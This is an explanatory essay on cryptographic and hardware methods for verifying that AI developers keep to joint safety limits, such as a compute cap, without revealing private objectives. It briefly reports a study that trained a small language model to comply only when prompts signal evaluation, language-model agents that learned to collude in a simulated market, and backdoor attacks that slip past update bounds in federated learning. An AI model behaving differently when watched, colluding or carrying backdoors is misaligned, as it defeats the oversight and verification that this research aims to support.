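# Verifying that AI systems meet joint safety limits without revealing private objectives

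## The problem and the tools

Several organisations that run AI systems may want to agree on a safety limit that covers all their systems together, such as a cap on the total computing power used for training. Each then wants evidence that the others are keeping to the limit. The simplest way to provide it would be to share their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training data, plans, and the goals they have given their systems, but none of them wants to do that. Verifying a joint safety limit without revealing private objectives means producing the evidence while keeping this information private. The methods come from cryptography and hardware security, and some of the thinking comes from nuclear arms control, where inspectors check weapons whose design they are not allowed to see.

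Verification must preserve secrecy. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) points out that states fear rivals will exploit weaknesses in their industrial and military systems, and companies fear losing the insights behind their competitive advantage. Relying on a trusted inspector creates what Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, call the recursive oversight problem, because the inspector then knows more than anyone else and someone has to oversee the inspector. They also describe a bundling problem. A customer who uses a driving licence to prove she is old enough to enter a bar also reveals everything else on the card, because a date of birth cut out of it would convince nobody. Most of the tools below are ways to prove one piece of information without revealing the rest.

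### A formal statement

Take n parties. Party i chooses xᵢ, which may be a whole AI system, a plan of action, or a single quantity such as the compute (computing power) in a training run. It chooses in pursuit of a private objective fᵢ, a goal, reward or cost function that it will not disclose. The joint limit consists of a function g of everyone's choices and a bound b, and the parties must convince one another that

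g(x₁, …, xₙ) ≤ b

without disclosing any fᵢ, and usually without disclosing the xᵢ either.

Engineers call problems of this kind generalized games. *NashOpt* (Bemporad, 2025) gives the examples of drivers on the same roads, wireless systems sharing bandwidth, and energy producers sharing transmission capacity. Research on these games mostly tries to compute an equilibrium, where no participant has an incentive or the possibility to change its own decision. The verification problem is narrower, since the parties have already made their choices, by any method, and want to show that those choices respect the limit. Privacy is a concern in both problems. *Harnessing Individual Motivation for Collective Efficiency* (2026), for example, assumes that each participant's cost function and its term in the shared constraint both contain information the participant does not want to disclose.

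Much of the problem's difficulty depends on the form of g. With **separate limits**, each party has its own bound, gᵢ(xᵢ) ≤ bᵢ, and the joint claim is the collection of individual claims. For example, if the limit is "No developer trains a model with more than 50 units of compute", each developer can prove its part alone.

A **sum limit** requires that g₁(x₁) + … + gₙ(xₙ) ≤ b. *Passivity-based Gradient-Play Dynamics for Distributed Generalized Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (2024) uses constraints of this form, where only party i knows gᵢ. No party can tell from its own value gᵢ(xᵢ) whether the limit holds, so some procedure has to combine the private values.

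With an **interaction limit**, g does not split into one term per party at all. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives the smallest possible case. Describe an agent by the set of capabilities it has, plus rules for which capabilities together produce a new one. Suppose one rule turns u₁ and u₂, held together, into a forbidden capability f. An agent with only u₁ can never reach f, and neither can an agent with only u₂, but the pair can. Spera proves that this cannot happen when every rule has a single prerequisite, and concedes that logicians and security researchers have known the underlying phenomenon for decades. The new part is the application to AI agents, and the precondition seems common enough there: 42.6% of the multi-tool task records that Spera examined contained a step needing several capabilities at once. (Most such steps are harmless, of course. Booking a trip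 has them.)

Danger can also come from how agents behave towards each other. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) cites experiments in which language-model agents in a simulated market learned, without being told to collude, to divide the market among themselves and earn more than competition would allow. Testing each agent alone would not have revealed this collusion.

Checking an interaction limit may be feasible when somebody has written down all the rules. In Spera's model, the time needed to work out everything a pooled set of capabilities can reach grows roughly in proportion to the size of the rule list, so parties could plausibly do it over hidden lists. Checking is much harder for open-ended agents that write and run their own programs. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, consider an agent that runs some program p and then, if p finishes,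 runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent is safe means predicting whether p finishes. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm solves for every program. Bounding memory and running time makes the question decidable, but it is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for such problems. These are worst-case results, so it may still be possible to build agents that are easy to check. Cryptography doesn't get around these results, because it can hide the inputs to a check but can't supply a check that works when the inputs are visible.

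### Why actions are easier to check than objectives

The secrets at stake differ in value. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. Training data can expose sources and customers, and the architecture (the model's internal layout) can expose engineering know-how. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, observe that a full declaration of how a developer uses its compute would contain its core intellectual property, while a declaration of which data centres it owns is far less useful to a competitor. They note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. The checking side can have secrets too. Harack writes that a test of whether a model knows how to make biological weapons may itself contain such knowledge, and that a developer who sees the questions in advance can train the model to pass.

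In the inequality above, g depends on the choices xᵢ and not on the objectives fᵢ. A verifier can therefore check total compute, or the load on a power line, without knowing why anyone chose those amounts. A claim like "our system does not aim to dominate the market" is about fᵢ itself, so evidence about actions is not enough to verify it.

Research on inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover an agent's reward function from its behaviour, makes the obstacle precise. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, an early paper in the field, already identified degeneracy as a key issue: many reward functions fit the same behaviour. One family of them is easy to write down. Let R(s, s′) be the reward for moving from state s to state s′, let γ be the factor by which the agent discounts the future, and let Φ be any function of the state whatever. Then

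R′(s, s′) = R(s, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

makes the same policies optimal as R does, because along any path the added terms cancel except for one that depends only on the starting point. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) contains a more general theorem. For a fixed environment, and for an agent whose choices include a controlled amount of randomness, one can assign each state any long-run value one pleases and still find a reward function that produces exactly the observed policy. More observation does not cure this. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that several reward functions typically remain even with infinite data, though it adds, fairly, that the ambiguity is harmless whenever all the candidates lead to the same outcome in the application at hand.

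The harmful case is an agent that behaves one way during testing and another way later. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that if an agent can detect signs of a test, good behavior in a finite set of tests shows only that it belongs to a class of agents that behave well in those tests. To demonstrate this, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when the prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently in equivalent contexts without that signal.

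A party could write down its objective and prove that the written version has certain properties. Such a proof would be useful for software that explicitly minimises a stated cost function, as a power-grid controller might. But no current method can show that a written objective matches what a trained neural network has learned to pursue.

### Three developers under one cap

Suppose three AI developers agree to use a combined total of no more than 100 units of training compute this year. Developer A uses 30, B uses 45 and C uses 20. Each wants to keep its own figure private because, although the figure is not itself an objective, a rival could infer a good deal about the developer's plans from it.

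Cryptographers begin by imagining a trusted third party that privately receives each developer's number. It could announce the total, 95, or only that the total is under the cap. Announcing the total reveals more, because each developer can subtract the numbers it already knows and learn the exact sum of the rest, rather than just an upper limit on it.

| Who is working it out | After "under the cap" | After "the total is 95" |
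|---|---|---|
| A, about B and C together | at most 70 | exactly 65 |
| B, about A and C together | at most 55 | exactly 50 |
| C, about A and B together | at most 80 | exactly 75 |
| A and C pooling their figures, about B | at most 50 | exactly 45 |

The last row shows that two developers who share their figures can subtract them from the total to get the third's. With only two developers, no collusion is needed. If only A and B were under the cap, the total would be 75, and A could subtract its own 30 to get B's 45. Lindell (2021) makes the same point in *Secure Multiparty Computation* with two people who learn each other's salaries by computing the average.

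The answer "under the cap" is safer, but it can still leak information if the parties can ask again. If the answers for caps of 100, 97 and 94 are yes, yes and no, the total must be 95, 96 or 97. A could also report a false 55 instead of 30, hear that the group is over the cap, and conclude that B and C use more than 45 between them. Lindell and Pinkas (2009), in *Secure Multiparty Computation for Privacy-Preserving Data Mining*, separate the question of which results are safe to compute from the question of how to compute them without revealing anything else. The tools that follow mostly address only the second question.

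### The tools

A **commitment** fixes a number without showing it. The cryptographer Crepeau compares it to a sealed envelope whose contents nobody outside can read (hiding) and the sender cannot change (binding). In one simple scheme, described in lecture notes from MIT, B commits to the number 45 by publishing c = hash(45 ‖ r). Here r is a long random number, ‖ means "followed by", and the hash function scrambles its input into a short string that nobody knows how to reverse. To open the commitment later, B reveals 45 and r, and anyone can recompute c. If B left out r, a rival could hash every figure from 0 to 100 and see which one matches. A Pedersen commitment hides the number even from an opponent with unlimited computing power, but binds the sender only as long as a certain mathematical problem stays hard. It also lets people add committed values without opening them, according to notes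 from the research institute FBK.

A **zero-knowledge proof** convinces a verifier that a statement about a secret is true and conveys nothing else. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s. In a standard illustration, a prover wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls, one red and one green, are different colours. The friend hides the balls behind his back, swaps them or not, shows them again, and asks whether he swapped. A prover who sees the colours always answers correctly, so an honest prover succeeds, which is called *completeness*. If the balls were the same colour, the prover would have to guess, with a one in two chance of being right each time and less than a one in a million chance of being right twenty times in a row. A false claim would therefore almost certainly be caught, which is called *soundness*. The friend never learns which ball is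 red. He could have written out the whole exchange beforehand, since it consists of his own swaps and the matching answers. The formal definition of *zero knowledge* is based on this property and requires that a simulator that does not know the secret could produce a transcript that looks the same.

Each guarantee protects one side, and only while that side follows the procedure. *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, by Philippe, Barak and Glaser, applies zero-knowledge proofs to physical objects instead of numbers, and warns that soundness may fail if the verifier strays from the procedure and secrets may leak if the prover does. A common digital form is the zkSNARK, a short proof that anyone can check without exchanging messages with the prover. Its soundness generally holds only against cheating provers with limited computing power. The field is mature enough to have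 an international standard on using zero-knowledge proofs for privacy, ISO/IEC 27565 (2026).

With a commitment and a zero-knowledge proof, B can show that its hidden figure is below 50, which is enough for a limit on B alone. A limit on the sum is harder to check because no developer knows all three numbers. **Secure multiparty computation** lets parties compute a function of their secret inputs and learn only the result. A common building block is Shamir's secret sharing, in which a dealer splits a secret into shares so that some minimum number of them recovers it and fewer reveal nothing about it. For three parties, a straight line is enough. Each developer draws a line with a random slope whose height at k = 0 is its secret. It then takes the line's heights at k = 1, 2 and 3, keeps one, and sends one to each of the other two developers.

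| | Held by A (k = 1) | Held by B (k = 2) | Held by C (k = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's line, 30 + 7k | 37 | 44 | 51 |
| B's line, 45 + 12k | 57 | 69 | 81 |
| C's line, 20 + 5k | 25 | 30 | 35 |
| Sum | 119 | 143 | 167 |

Each developer adds up its own column and publishes the sum. The three sums lie on the line 95 + 24k, so anyone can trace it back to k = 0 and find 95. A single height says nothing about the line's starting point. (Strictly, this holds only if the parties calculate with remainders modulo a large prime, as real protocols do; with ordinary numbers a small share would hint at a small secret.)

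Revealing less requires more computation. To announce only "under the cap", the developers must keep the column sums secret and compare the shared total with 100 before they open anything. Addition on shares needs no communication, as Lindell explains, but every multiplication needs another exchange of messages, and comparing two hidden numbers takes many multiplications.

**Homomorphic encryption**, another way to do this, lets a computer calculate on encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted answer, so a server could add the three figures without reading them. Someone has to decrypt the answer, but anyone who held the whole key could also decrypt the individual figures, so the parties would want to split the key among themselves. Trask and colleagues report that homomorphic encryption takes heavy computation even for fairly simple tasks, while multiparty computation takes less computation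 but many more messages.

A **secure enclave** replaces most of this mathematics with hardware. It is a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The developers inspect a short program that adds three numbers and compares the sum with 100. They then send their encrypted figures to the enclave, which runs the program and signs the result along with a statement of which code it ran (remote attestation). The method can handle far larger computations than the cryptographic tools, but everyone must trust the chip and the company that made it. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers can break current versions. Harack thinks the technology is probably good enough for commercial secrets, but would not rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China.

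**Differential privacy** limits leaks through the result itself. It adds random noise so that changing one party's data changes the probability of any published answer by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. This works well for statistics on thousands of people but is close to useless for three developers. If each developer's figure can lie anywhere between 0 and 100, the standard method with ε = 1 adds noise with a typical size of about 140 units to a total that is supposed to stay under 100.

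### Cheats and coalitions

Each of these guarantees depends on an assumption about how badly the participants may behave. An *honest-but-curious* party follows the protocol but studies every message it receives for clues. A *malicious* party may do anything, including sending inconsistent shares or quitting halfway. Lindell also describes an intermediate type, the *covert* cheat, who is willing to break the rules but is caught by the protocol with some chosen probability. This may be the most realistic model of a company with a reputation to lose.

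The other assumption is about numbers. The straight lines above protect B against A or C acting alone. If A and C pool their shares of B's line, 57 and 81, they can work out that it rises by 12 a step and starts from 45. The size of coalition that a protocol can withstand is its collusion threshold. Lindell summarises the known limits for t cheating parties out of n:

- If t is less than n/3, the parties can compute any function securely, and every honest party is sure to get its result.
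- If t is less than n/2, the same holds as long as the parties also have a broadcast channel, a way to send a message that everyone can be sure everyone else received identically.
- If t is n/2 or more, the parties can still protect their secrets, but nobody can guarantee in general that honest parties get a result.

With a broadcast channel, the three developers can tolerate one malicious member but not two. Two rivals with no third party are always in the worst position on the list, since either one could be the cheat. Lindell and Pinkas explain that a cheat in that position can see the answer and stop the protocol before the other side sees it. Under a treaty, the other side would at least notice, and could treat stopping early as a breach.

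### False figures and missing machines

Suppose B used 60 units but enters 45. The true total is 110, yet every proof passes, and the protocol correctly reports that 30, 45 and 20 add up to less than 100. Secure computation imitates an ideal third party, and participants can lie to an ideal third party, a point Lindell says people sometimes misunderstand. **Input truthfulness** means that the secret numbers match the facts. One partial remedy is to accept only inputs signed by a source the others trust, such as an auditor or a meter, and to check the signatures inside the hidden computation. This can add considerable overhead, and the parties must then trust whoever signs.

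B might instead report its main data centre accurately and say nothing about a second one. **Coverage** means that the declared systems, chips or weapons are all that exist. No calculation on declared numbers can detect an undeclared data centre, so evidence of coverage has to come from outside: chip sales records, power use, satellite images, whistleblowers or spies. Baker and colleagues likewise split the verification of AI agreements into showing that declared uses of compute comply and showing that there are no undeclared uses. They argue that a scheme is about as strong as its weakest part, because a cheat will pick the part where detection is least likely. Small violations of both kinds can also add up. If B under-reports by 3 units and hides another 3 elsewhere, either violation alone leaves the true total at 98, but together they bring it to 101.

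Any scheme for checking a joint limit therefore raises four questions: what exactly it proves, how much computation and communication it needs, whom the parties must trust, and what it leaks or leaves unchecked. The shared lines in the example prove that three submitted figures add up to 95, using a handful of additions and messages. They require that all three developers follow the rules and that no two of them collude. They leak the total, and they don't check whether the figures are true or whether there is a fourth developer.

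## Federated learning: adding up hidden contributions

Federated learning trains one model on data that stays on many separate devices. For example, a model that predicts the next word on a phone keyboard would learn most from what people type, but people don't want to upload their messages. So a central server sends the current model to a sample of phones. Each phone trains its copy on its own text and sends back an update, a list of numbers giving the change it would make to each parameter. The server adds up the updates, applies the result to the model, and starts another round.

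Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) warn in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* that someone who inspects a user's latest update can still sometimes learn individual words the user typed. But the server doesn't need to see individual updates, because training uses only their sum. Secure aggregation, a special case of secure multiparty computation, gives the server only that sum.

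The same protocol can check a limit on a sum, and the setup matches the formal statement above fairly closely. Each phone's private objective is to reduce the model's errors on data that nobody else sees, and it picks its update xᵢ to do this. The server learns x₁ + … + xₙ without learning any individual xᵢ.

### Masks that cancel

The protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues begins with key agreement, which lets two parties agree on a shared secret even while others listen. Developer A picks a secret number a and publishes gᵃ, where g is a public number and the arithmetic is chosen so that nobody knows how to recover a from gᵃ. B does the same with b. A then raises B's published value to the power a, B raises A's to the power b, and both get gᵃᵇ, which nobody else can compute. They use it to seed a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that expands a short seed into as many random-looking numbers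 as they need. Each pair can therefore share a mask of a million numbers after exchanging a few dozen bytes.

In every pair, one party adds the mask to its input and the other subtracts it. Suppose the three developers from the earlier example have compute figures of 30, 45 and 20, and calculate modulo 1,000, keeping only the last three digits and adding 1,000 to anything negative. A and B share the mask 417, A and C share 260, and B and C share 88.

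| Developer | Figure | Masks | Value sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | + 417 + 260 | 707 |
| B | 45 | − 417 + 88 | 716 |
| C | 20 | − 260 − 88 | 672 |
| Sum (modulo 1,000) | 95 | 0 | 95 |

The server adds 707, 716 and 672, gets 2,095, and drops the thousands to find 95. None of the three values is any use alone. Someone who sees 707 and knows neither of A's masks could explain it by any figure from 0 to 999. (A and C together could strip off B's masks, but as before, the total would give them B's figure anyway.)

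Phones often lose their connection, and the masks cancel only if everybody reports. If C drops out after agreeing on masks but before sending anything, the server gets 707 + 716 = 1,423, which is 423 modulo 1,000, when the right answer for A and B is 75. The difference of 348 is the sum of C's two masks, 260 and 88. To prepare for this, each party uses Shamir's secret sharing to split its secret key among the others, so that any t of them can rebuild it. The server collects t shares of C's key, recomputes the two masks, and subtracts them.

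This repair creates a new weakness. If C was only slow, its 672 may arrive after the server has rebuilt C's key. The server can then add 348 to 672 and recover C's 20. A dishonest server could also do this by falsely reporting that C had dropped out.

Bonawitz and colleagues fix this weakness by adding a second mask, which each party draws alone and whose seed it also splits into shares. Suppose C's private mask is 333, so that C sends 672 + 333 = 1,005, which is 5 modulo 1,000. A server that has the pairwise masks can now recover only 353, which is C's figure plus the private mask. At the end of the protocol, the server requests shares of the private-mask seeds for parties whose values arrived, and shares of the pairwise keys for parties whose values did not. An honest participant never hands over both kinds of share for the same party.

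A lying server might still try to collect both, by telling some participants that C dropped out and others that C survived. The threshold t has to be high enough to prevent this. Suppose c of the n participants work with the server. Each honest participant reveals one share concerning C and each colluder reveals two, so the server gets at most n + c shares. It needs t shares of each kind to unmask C, so it cannot do so if 2t > n + c. With 100 participants and 33 colluders, t = 67 is enough, and the protocol still finishes if 33 participants drop out.

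Two more precautions guard against a server that breaks the rules. In an extra round, participants sign the list of survivors and check one another's signatures, which stops the server from showing different lists to different people. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) notes that the protection in the less demanding version, which skips this round, assumes the server is honest and consistent about who dropped out. Participants also need a trusted directory of one another's public keys. Otherwise the server could invent all the other participants and collect every share of C's key itself.

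With these precautions, Bonawitz and colleagues prove that even a server that deviates from the protocol learns no honest party's input except as part of a sum. The proof covers only privacy, and a dishonest participant can still corrupt the total or stop the protocol.

### The cost of hiding a sum

Even in 2017, the extra communication was modest. Bonawitz and colleagues calculated that each of 1,024 clients with an update of about a million 16-bit numbers would send 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. Time was the bigger problem. In tests of a prototype with 1,000 clients and 100,000 numbers each, a client needed 1.7 seconds of computing. The server needed 4.9 seconds if every client stayed, three minutes if 10% dropped out at the worst moment, and almost seven minutes if 30% did, because it had to regenerate every mask that a missing client had shared with a remaining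 one.

*Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* (Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2020) showed that most of those masks are unnecessary, because each client can share masks with a small random set of neighbours instead of with everyone. Among 10,000 clients, each needs to communicate with only 3% of the others to be sure that its input is summed with at least 5,000 other inputs, even if 5% of the clients are corrupt and another 5% drop out. Against an honest-but-curious server, the protocol can handle a billion clients with the same per-client overhead that the 2017 protocol had for a thousand.

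*ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) then reduced the server's work by replacing the stretched seeds with a form of encryption that lets the server remove all the masks from the total in one step. With 10,000 clients, a million numbers each and 10% dropouts, the server's recovery time fell from 1,650 seconds to 10.

After that, much of the remaining delay came from waiting. In each round, a server gives clients a fixed time to answer and treats latecomers as dropouts. If a nine-round protocol can survive 10% dropouts in total, it can lose only about 1% of clients per round, so the server has to wait longer each time. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) presents a three-round protocol that finished in 37 to 55 seconds in simulations with 1,000 clients, compared with at least 203 to 341 seconds for a version of ACORN that needs 9 to 13 rounds. Nobody had implemented that version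 of ACORN, so its computing time was estimated by counting operations. *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024), from Google, describes protocols in which a client sends a single message when it is ready and never waits for other clients.

The newest design, *DisAgg* (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, 2026), replaces masks with shares. Each client splits its whole update into shares and sends one to each member of a committee, which the server picks at random from the clients. The members add up the shares they hold and pass on the sums, much as the three developers did with their straight lines. For 100,000 clients with 100,000 parameters each, one round took 65 seconds, compared with 298 for the best previous protocol. These totals combine measured computing times with network times based on assumed 5G speeds.

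The improvement requires more work from committee members. Each member spent 19 seconds computing in that test, compared with a fifth of a second in the older protocol. With a million clients and a million parameters, the fastest configuration would have each member's phone download more than 12 GB per round. Using a larger committee reduces this to about 269 MB and is still three times as fast as the older protocol.

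Most of this engineering is designed for long updates and very large numbers of participants. A joint limit on one number per party is a much smaller task, but its overhead is proportionally higher. *Secret Sharing Sharing For Highly Scalable Secure Aggregation* (2022) notes that for an input of 100 numbers, the 2017 protocol multiplies a client's communication by roughly the number of parties it shares masks with. Even with a large multiple, three developers adding up three numbers would send very little data.

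### Proving that a hidden figure is in range

Masks hide dishonest inputs as well as honest ones. Modulo 1,000, 980 is equivalent to −20. If B entered 980, the server would compute 30 + 980 + 20 = 1,030 and announce a total of 30, so everyone would think they were well under the cap. In federated learning, a client can multiply its update by 100 so that it outweighs the others. Bonawitz and colleagues recognized the problem in 2017 but didn't solve it, because with the methods they knew, a single proof that an input was in range would have required more resources than their entire protocol.

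Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh published one solution the same year, a system called Prio. Each client splits its number into random parts that add up to the number and sends one part to each of several servers. Each server adds up the parts it received from all the clients, and the servers combine these subtotals into the grand total. No server sees a client's full number, but together the servers can check a proof about it.

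Suppose B has to prove that its hidden number, 45, lies between 0 and 50. B writes 45 in binary, as 101101, and splits each of the six bits into secret shares for the servers. The servers must verify that the bits recombine to the shared number and that each bit b satisfies b × (b − 1) = 0, which is true only of 0 and 1. Any number that passes is between 0 and 63. B then does the same for 50 − 45 = 5, which shows that the difference isn't negative and so B's number is at most 50. The whole check takes 12 multiplications.

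Since multiplying shares takes extra messages, Prio has the client do the multiplying and the servers check it:

1. B finds a polynomial f that passes through the 12 left-hand factors, so that f(1) is the first, f(2) the second and so on, and a polynomial g that does the same for the right-hand factors.
2. B multiplies them to get h = f × g, whose values at 1 to 12 are the 12 products, and sends each server a share of h.
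3. Each server works out its own shares of f and g, using only additions and multiplications by public constants.
4. The servers pick a random point r and test whether f(r) × g(r) = h(r), without revealing the values themselves.

If B lied about any product, the two sides are different polynomials, which can agree at only a few points. *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) states that a false claim passes with probability at most (2M − 2)/|F|, where M is the number of multiplications and |F| is the number of values the arithmetic allows. With 12 multiplications and 64-bit arithmetic, this limit is about one in 10¹⁸.

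Secrecy holds as long as at least one server is honest, but soundness requires all of them to be. If the three developers ran one server each, every developer could rely on its own server to keep its figure secret. But B's server might help a false proof from B pass, so A and C would need some way to check that server too.

With a single server, someone else has to check the updates, and Roy Chowdhury and colleagues have the clients do it. Each client splits its update and its proof among all the others using Shamir's scheme, so that many different subsets of clients can verify the proof and the server can correct for clients who lie. The system can enforce any rule expressible as additions and multiplications. With 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, it trained a model to read handwritten digits as accurately as if there had been no attack, and each round took 2.4 seconds. The drawback is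 that every client has to send shares of its update and proof to every other client.

Other designers settled for simpler rules, called norm bounds. One kind caps the largest number in an update (the L∞ norm). Another caps the update's overall length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries (the L2 norm). Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, have each client commit to every entry separately and attach zero-knowledge proofs that the entries are in range. Bell and colleagues, in ACORN, use one short commitment for the whole update and fold all the conditions into a single equation. Their comparison shows how much this saves in data sent by each client:

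| Protocol | 100 clients, 10,000 entries | 1,000 clients, about 262,000 entries |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 31 KB | 705 KB |
| Masks only, no bound (Bell and colleagues, 2020) | 45 KB | 1,030 KB |
| EIFFeL | 94 MB | 240 GB (extrapolated) |
| RoFL | over 2 MB (extrapolated) | over 51 MB |
| ACORN, stops if a client cheats | 47 KB | 1,032 KB |
| ACORN, removes the cheat | 365 KB | 1,350 KB |

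In ACORN the bound therefore adds almost nothing to the bandwidth, but proving it takes computing time. In end-to-end tests of the version that stops, proving an L2 bound raised a client's time per round from 1.2 to 6.7 seconds for a small digit-reading model and from 285 to 520 seconds for a text model. The largest relative increase was from 0.9 to 19 seconds, for an image model that trains very quickly.

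Stopping the run is a poor response when there are thousands of anonymous clients, because one saboteur can then block training permanently. Three developers under a treaty could investigate a failed run, but a keyboard company can't do that with 10,000 phones, so it needs a protocol that discards the bad input and continues. Ma and colleagues' protocol does this in three rounds. Malicious clients can affect its total only by misreporting within the permitted range. A client's proofs take between 1 and 15 seconds on a laptop for updates of about 1,000 to 16,000 numbers. Updates in modern AI are far larger, and Ma and colleagues say large language models are beyond the system's scope.

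Ma and colleagues also note that their privacy proof assumes the server follows the protocol. The usual way to prove privacy against a malicious server is to change some of a simulated client's random values after the fact, which no longer works once the client has committed to those values in a range proof. They add that RoFL and the aborting version of ACORN both claimed privacy against a malicious server without formally proving it for the protocol with bounds included. This is a real weakness for mutually suspicious parties, because one of them, or someone they all have to trust, would be running the server.

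### Harm within the limit

Bounding the size of updates stops crude attacks well. Lycklama and colleagues tested attackers who try to plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only on inputs the attacker has chosen. With no bound, an attacker who controlled one client in a single round could make a digit classifier read 7s as 1s, or an image classifier label green cars as birds, by multiplying the malicious update by 30 or 100. An L2 bound prevented this. An attacker who controlled one client in every round could keep such backdoors working more than 95% of the time on the digits and more than 80% on the cars. A suitable bound stopped that too, with hardly any loss of accuracy on ordinary images.

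Bounds did much less against backdoors on rare inputs, such as 7s written in the European style or photographs of one airline's planes. Few honest clients have such images, so their updates do little to counteract the backdoor, and the attacker can succeed without a large update. Lycklama and colleagues attribute the problem to memorisation, which models need to do well on rare examples and which the attacker exploits.

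How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. Bell and colleagues cite Shejwalkar and colleagues' conclusion that norm bounds are enough to protect real deployments from attackers who only want to make the model worse. The bounds are not enough against a patient attacker with a narrow target, and nobody in this literature seems to claim that they are.

When a joint limit works by capping contributions, the proof covers the size of each hidden number but not its purpose, so an update of ordinary size can carry a backdoor. The proof also doesn't establish that the inputs are true, so a false entry of 45 from B would still pass.

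### What the sum gives away

Hidden sums can still expose a participant's contribution if the server sees enough of them. Suppose the three developers report a total of 95 one month, C misses the next month, and A and B report 75 with their figures unchanged. The server can subtract to find C's figure of 20, even though the protocol worked correctly both times. Updates in federated learning change from round to round, so the subtraction is less exact, but Ma and colleagues cite work by So and colleagues showing that a server can still infer a client's data from the sums of many rounds if it doesn't choose the participants carefully. So and colleagues propose dividing clients into groups that always take part together, so that no two sums differ by a single client.

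A dishonest server can attack more quickly by manipulating what clients receive, because secure aggregation protects only what they send back. Pasquini and colleagues showed that a server can extract one client's contribution from the sum by sending different, specially crafted models to different clients. Bell and colleagues say that their security proofs assume this attack doesn't take place.

The attack depends on clients not comparing the models they received, so clients can exchange hashes of those models and stop if the hashes differ. In the mask-based protocols, they can mix the hash into the masks, which then cancel only if everyone has the same model. Ma and colleagues propose that clients send their hashes to the committee that helps decrypt the total, and that the committee exclude any client whose hash differs from the majority's. These checks show that everyone received the same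 model, but not that the model is harmless.

Differential privacy uses random noise to limit what the sum itself reveals about any participant. It suits secure aggregation, with its many participants, better than it suits three developers. Suppose that protecting any one participant takes noise with a standard deviation of 100 in the total. The standard deviation of the total noise grows only with the square root of the number of people adding it, so each of 10,000 participants can add noise with a standard deviation of just 1, while the masks hide the individual contributions. If each participant relied on its own noise instead, it would have to add the full 100, and the noise in the total would have a standard deviation of 10,000. Mehmood and colleagues call sharing the noise in this way distributed differential privacy and point out that it removes the need to trust the server to add the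 noise. It does need most participants to add their share, and those who skip it or tell the server what they added weaken the protection for everyone else.

### What operators run, and why they changed it

The best-known deployment of secure aggregation is Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, which the Austrian security centre A-SIT uses as its example in a survey of these protocols. Bell and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, say secure aggregation is used at large scale for predictive typing and text selection. They report that the minimum number of clients per sum ranges from 100 to 10,000, depending on the application. Larger groups give more privacy, or the same privacy with less noise.

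Prio came into use for statistics, where the inputs are short and checking their range matters more than speed on long vectors. Mozilla tested it on Firefox telemetry, the routine measurements developers use to see how the browser is behaving. During the Covid pandemic, Apple and Google built it into their exposure-notification system so that health authorities could count events such as warnings shown to users without learning which phones had shown them. Each phone split its report between two servers. The Internet Security Research Group, a nonprofit, ran one, and the US National Institutes of Health ran the other.

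The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, then took up the design as the Distributed Aggregation Protocol. A browser or phone encrypts one share of its report for each of two servers, the servers jointly check the proof, and a separate collector receives only the total. The protocol sets a minimum number of reports per total and bars the servers from using one report in two totals. These rules prevent the simplest kind of subtraction, but only if at least one server enforces them.

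Almost nobody uses two-server systems in federated learning, although they are faster than single-server ones and come with built-in validity proofs. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the difficulties of adding a second server. If one company runs both servers, outsiders have little reason to believe that the two are separate, and if it brings in another organisation, it takes on extra engineering and operational risk. The second server also has to do work for every client of every application. Divvi Up, a service that runs such servers for others, charges a fee and negotiates a contract with each customer. Rival states or companies may find this easier than a keyboard maker does, because they are already separate organisations and each has a strong reason to run its own server.

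Google has since moved some of its federated work into secure enclaves, including a system that finds new words for Gboard. In a 2024 review of their deployments, its researchers described two problems that enclaves could help with. Phones differ so much in speed and connection that they are hard to coordinate, and when a server adds the noise for differential privacy, as Gboard's did, users cannot verify that it has done so.

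In the new design, a phone encrypts its data so that only an enclave running an approved program can decrypt it. Google lists the approved programs in a public log, where outsiders can inspect the code, including the part that adds the noise. Phones can upload whenever they like, and the program can compute much more than a sum. But users have to trust the hardware, whereas the older protocols relied on arithmetic.

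## Satellites, power lines and AI agents: private plans under a shared limit

Two satellites can each be on a good orbit and still be about to collide. Their safety depends on both orbits together, so this is an interaction limit, which can't be checked by adding up separate figures. Many operators won't share precise orbits, for commercial or national security reasons, so several research groups have used secure multiparty computation to calculate collision risk without revealing the orbits.

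### Collision risk between hidden orbits

An operator never knows exactly where its satellite will be, so it describes the predicted position as a bell-shaped cloud of possibilities. For the moment of closest approach, software combines the clouds of the two satellites into one and looks at it in the plane at right angles to their relative motion. The satellites collide if their centres pass within R, the sum of their radii. If the predicted miss is (xₘ, yₘ) and the combined uncertainty has standard deviations σₓ and σᵧ, the probability of a collision is

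P = 1/(2πσₓσᵧ) ∬ exp(−(x − xₘ)²/2σₓ² − (y − yₘ)²/2σᵧ²) dx dy

over the disc x² + y² ≤ R².

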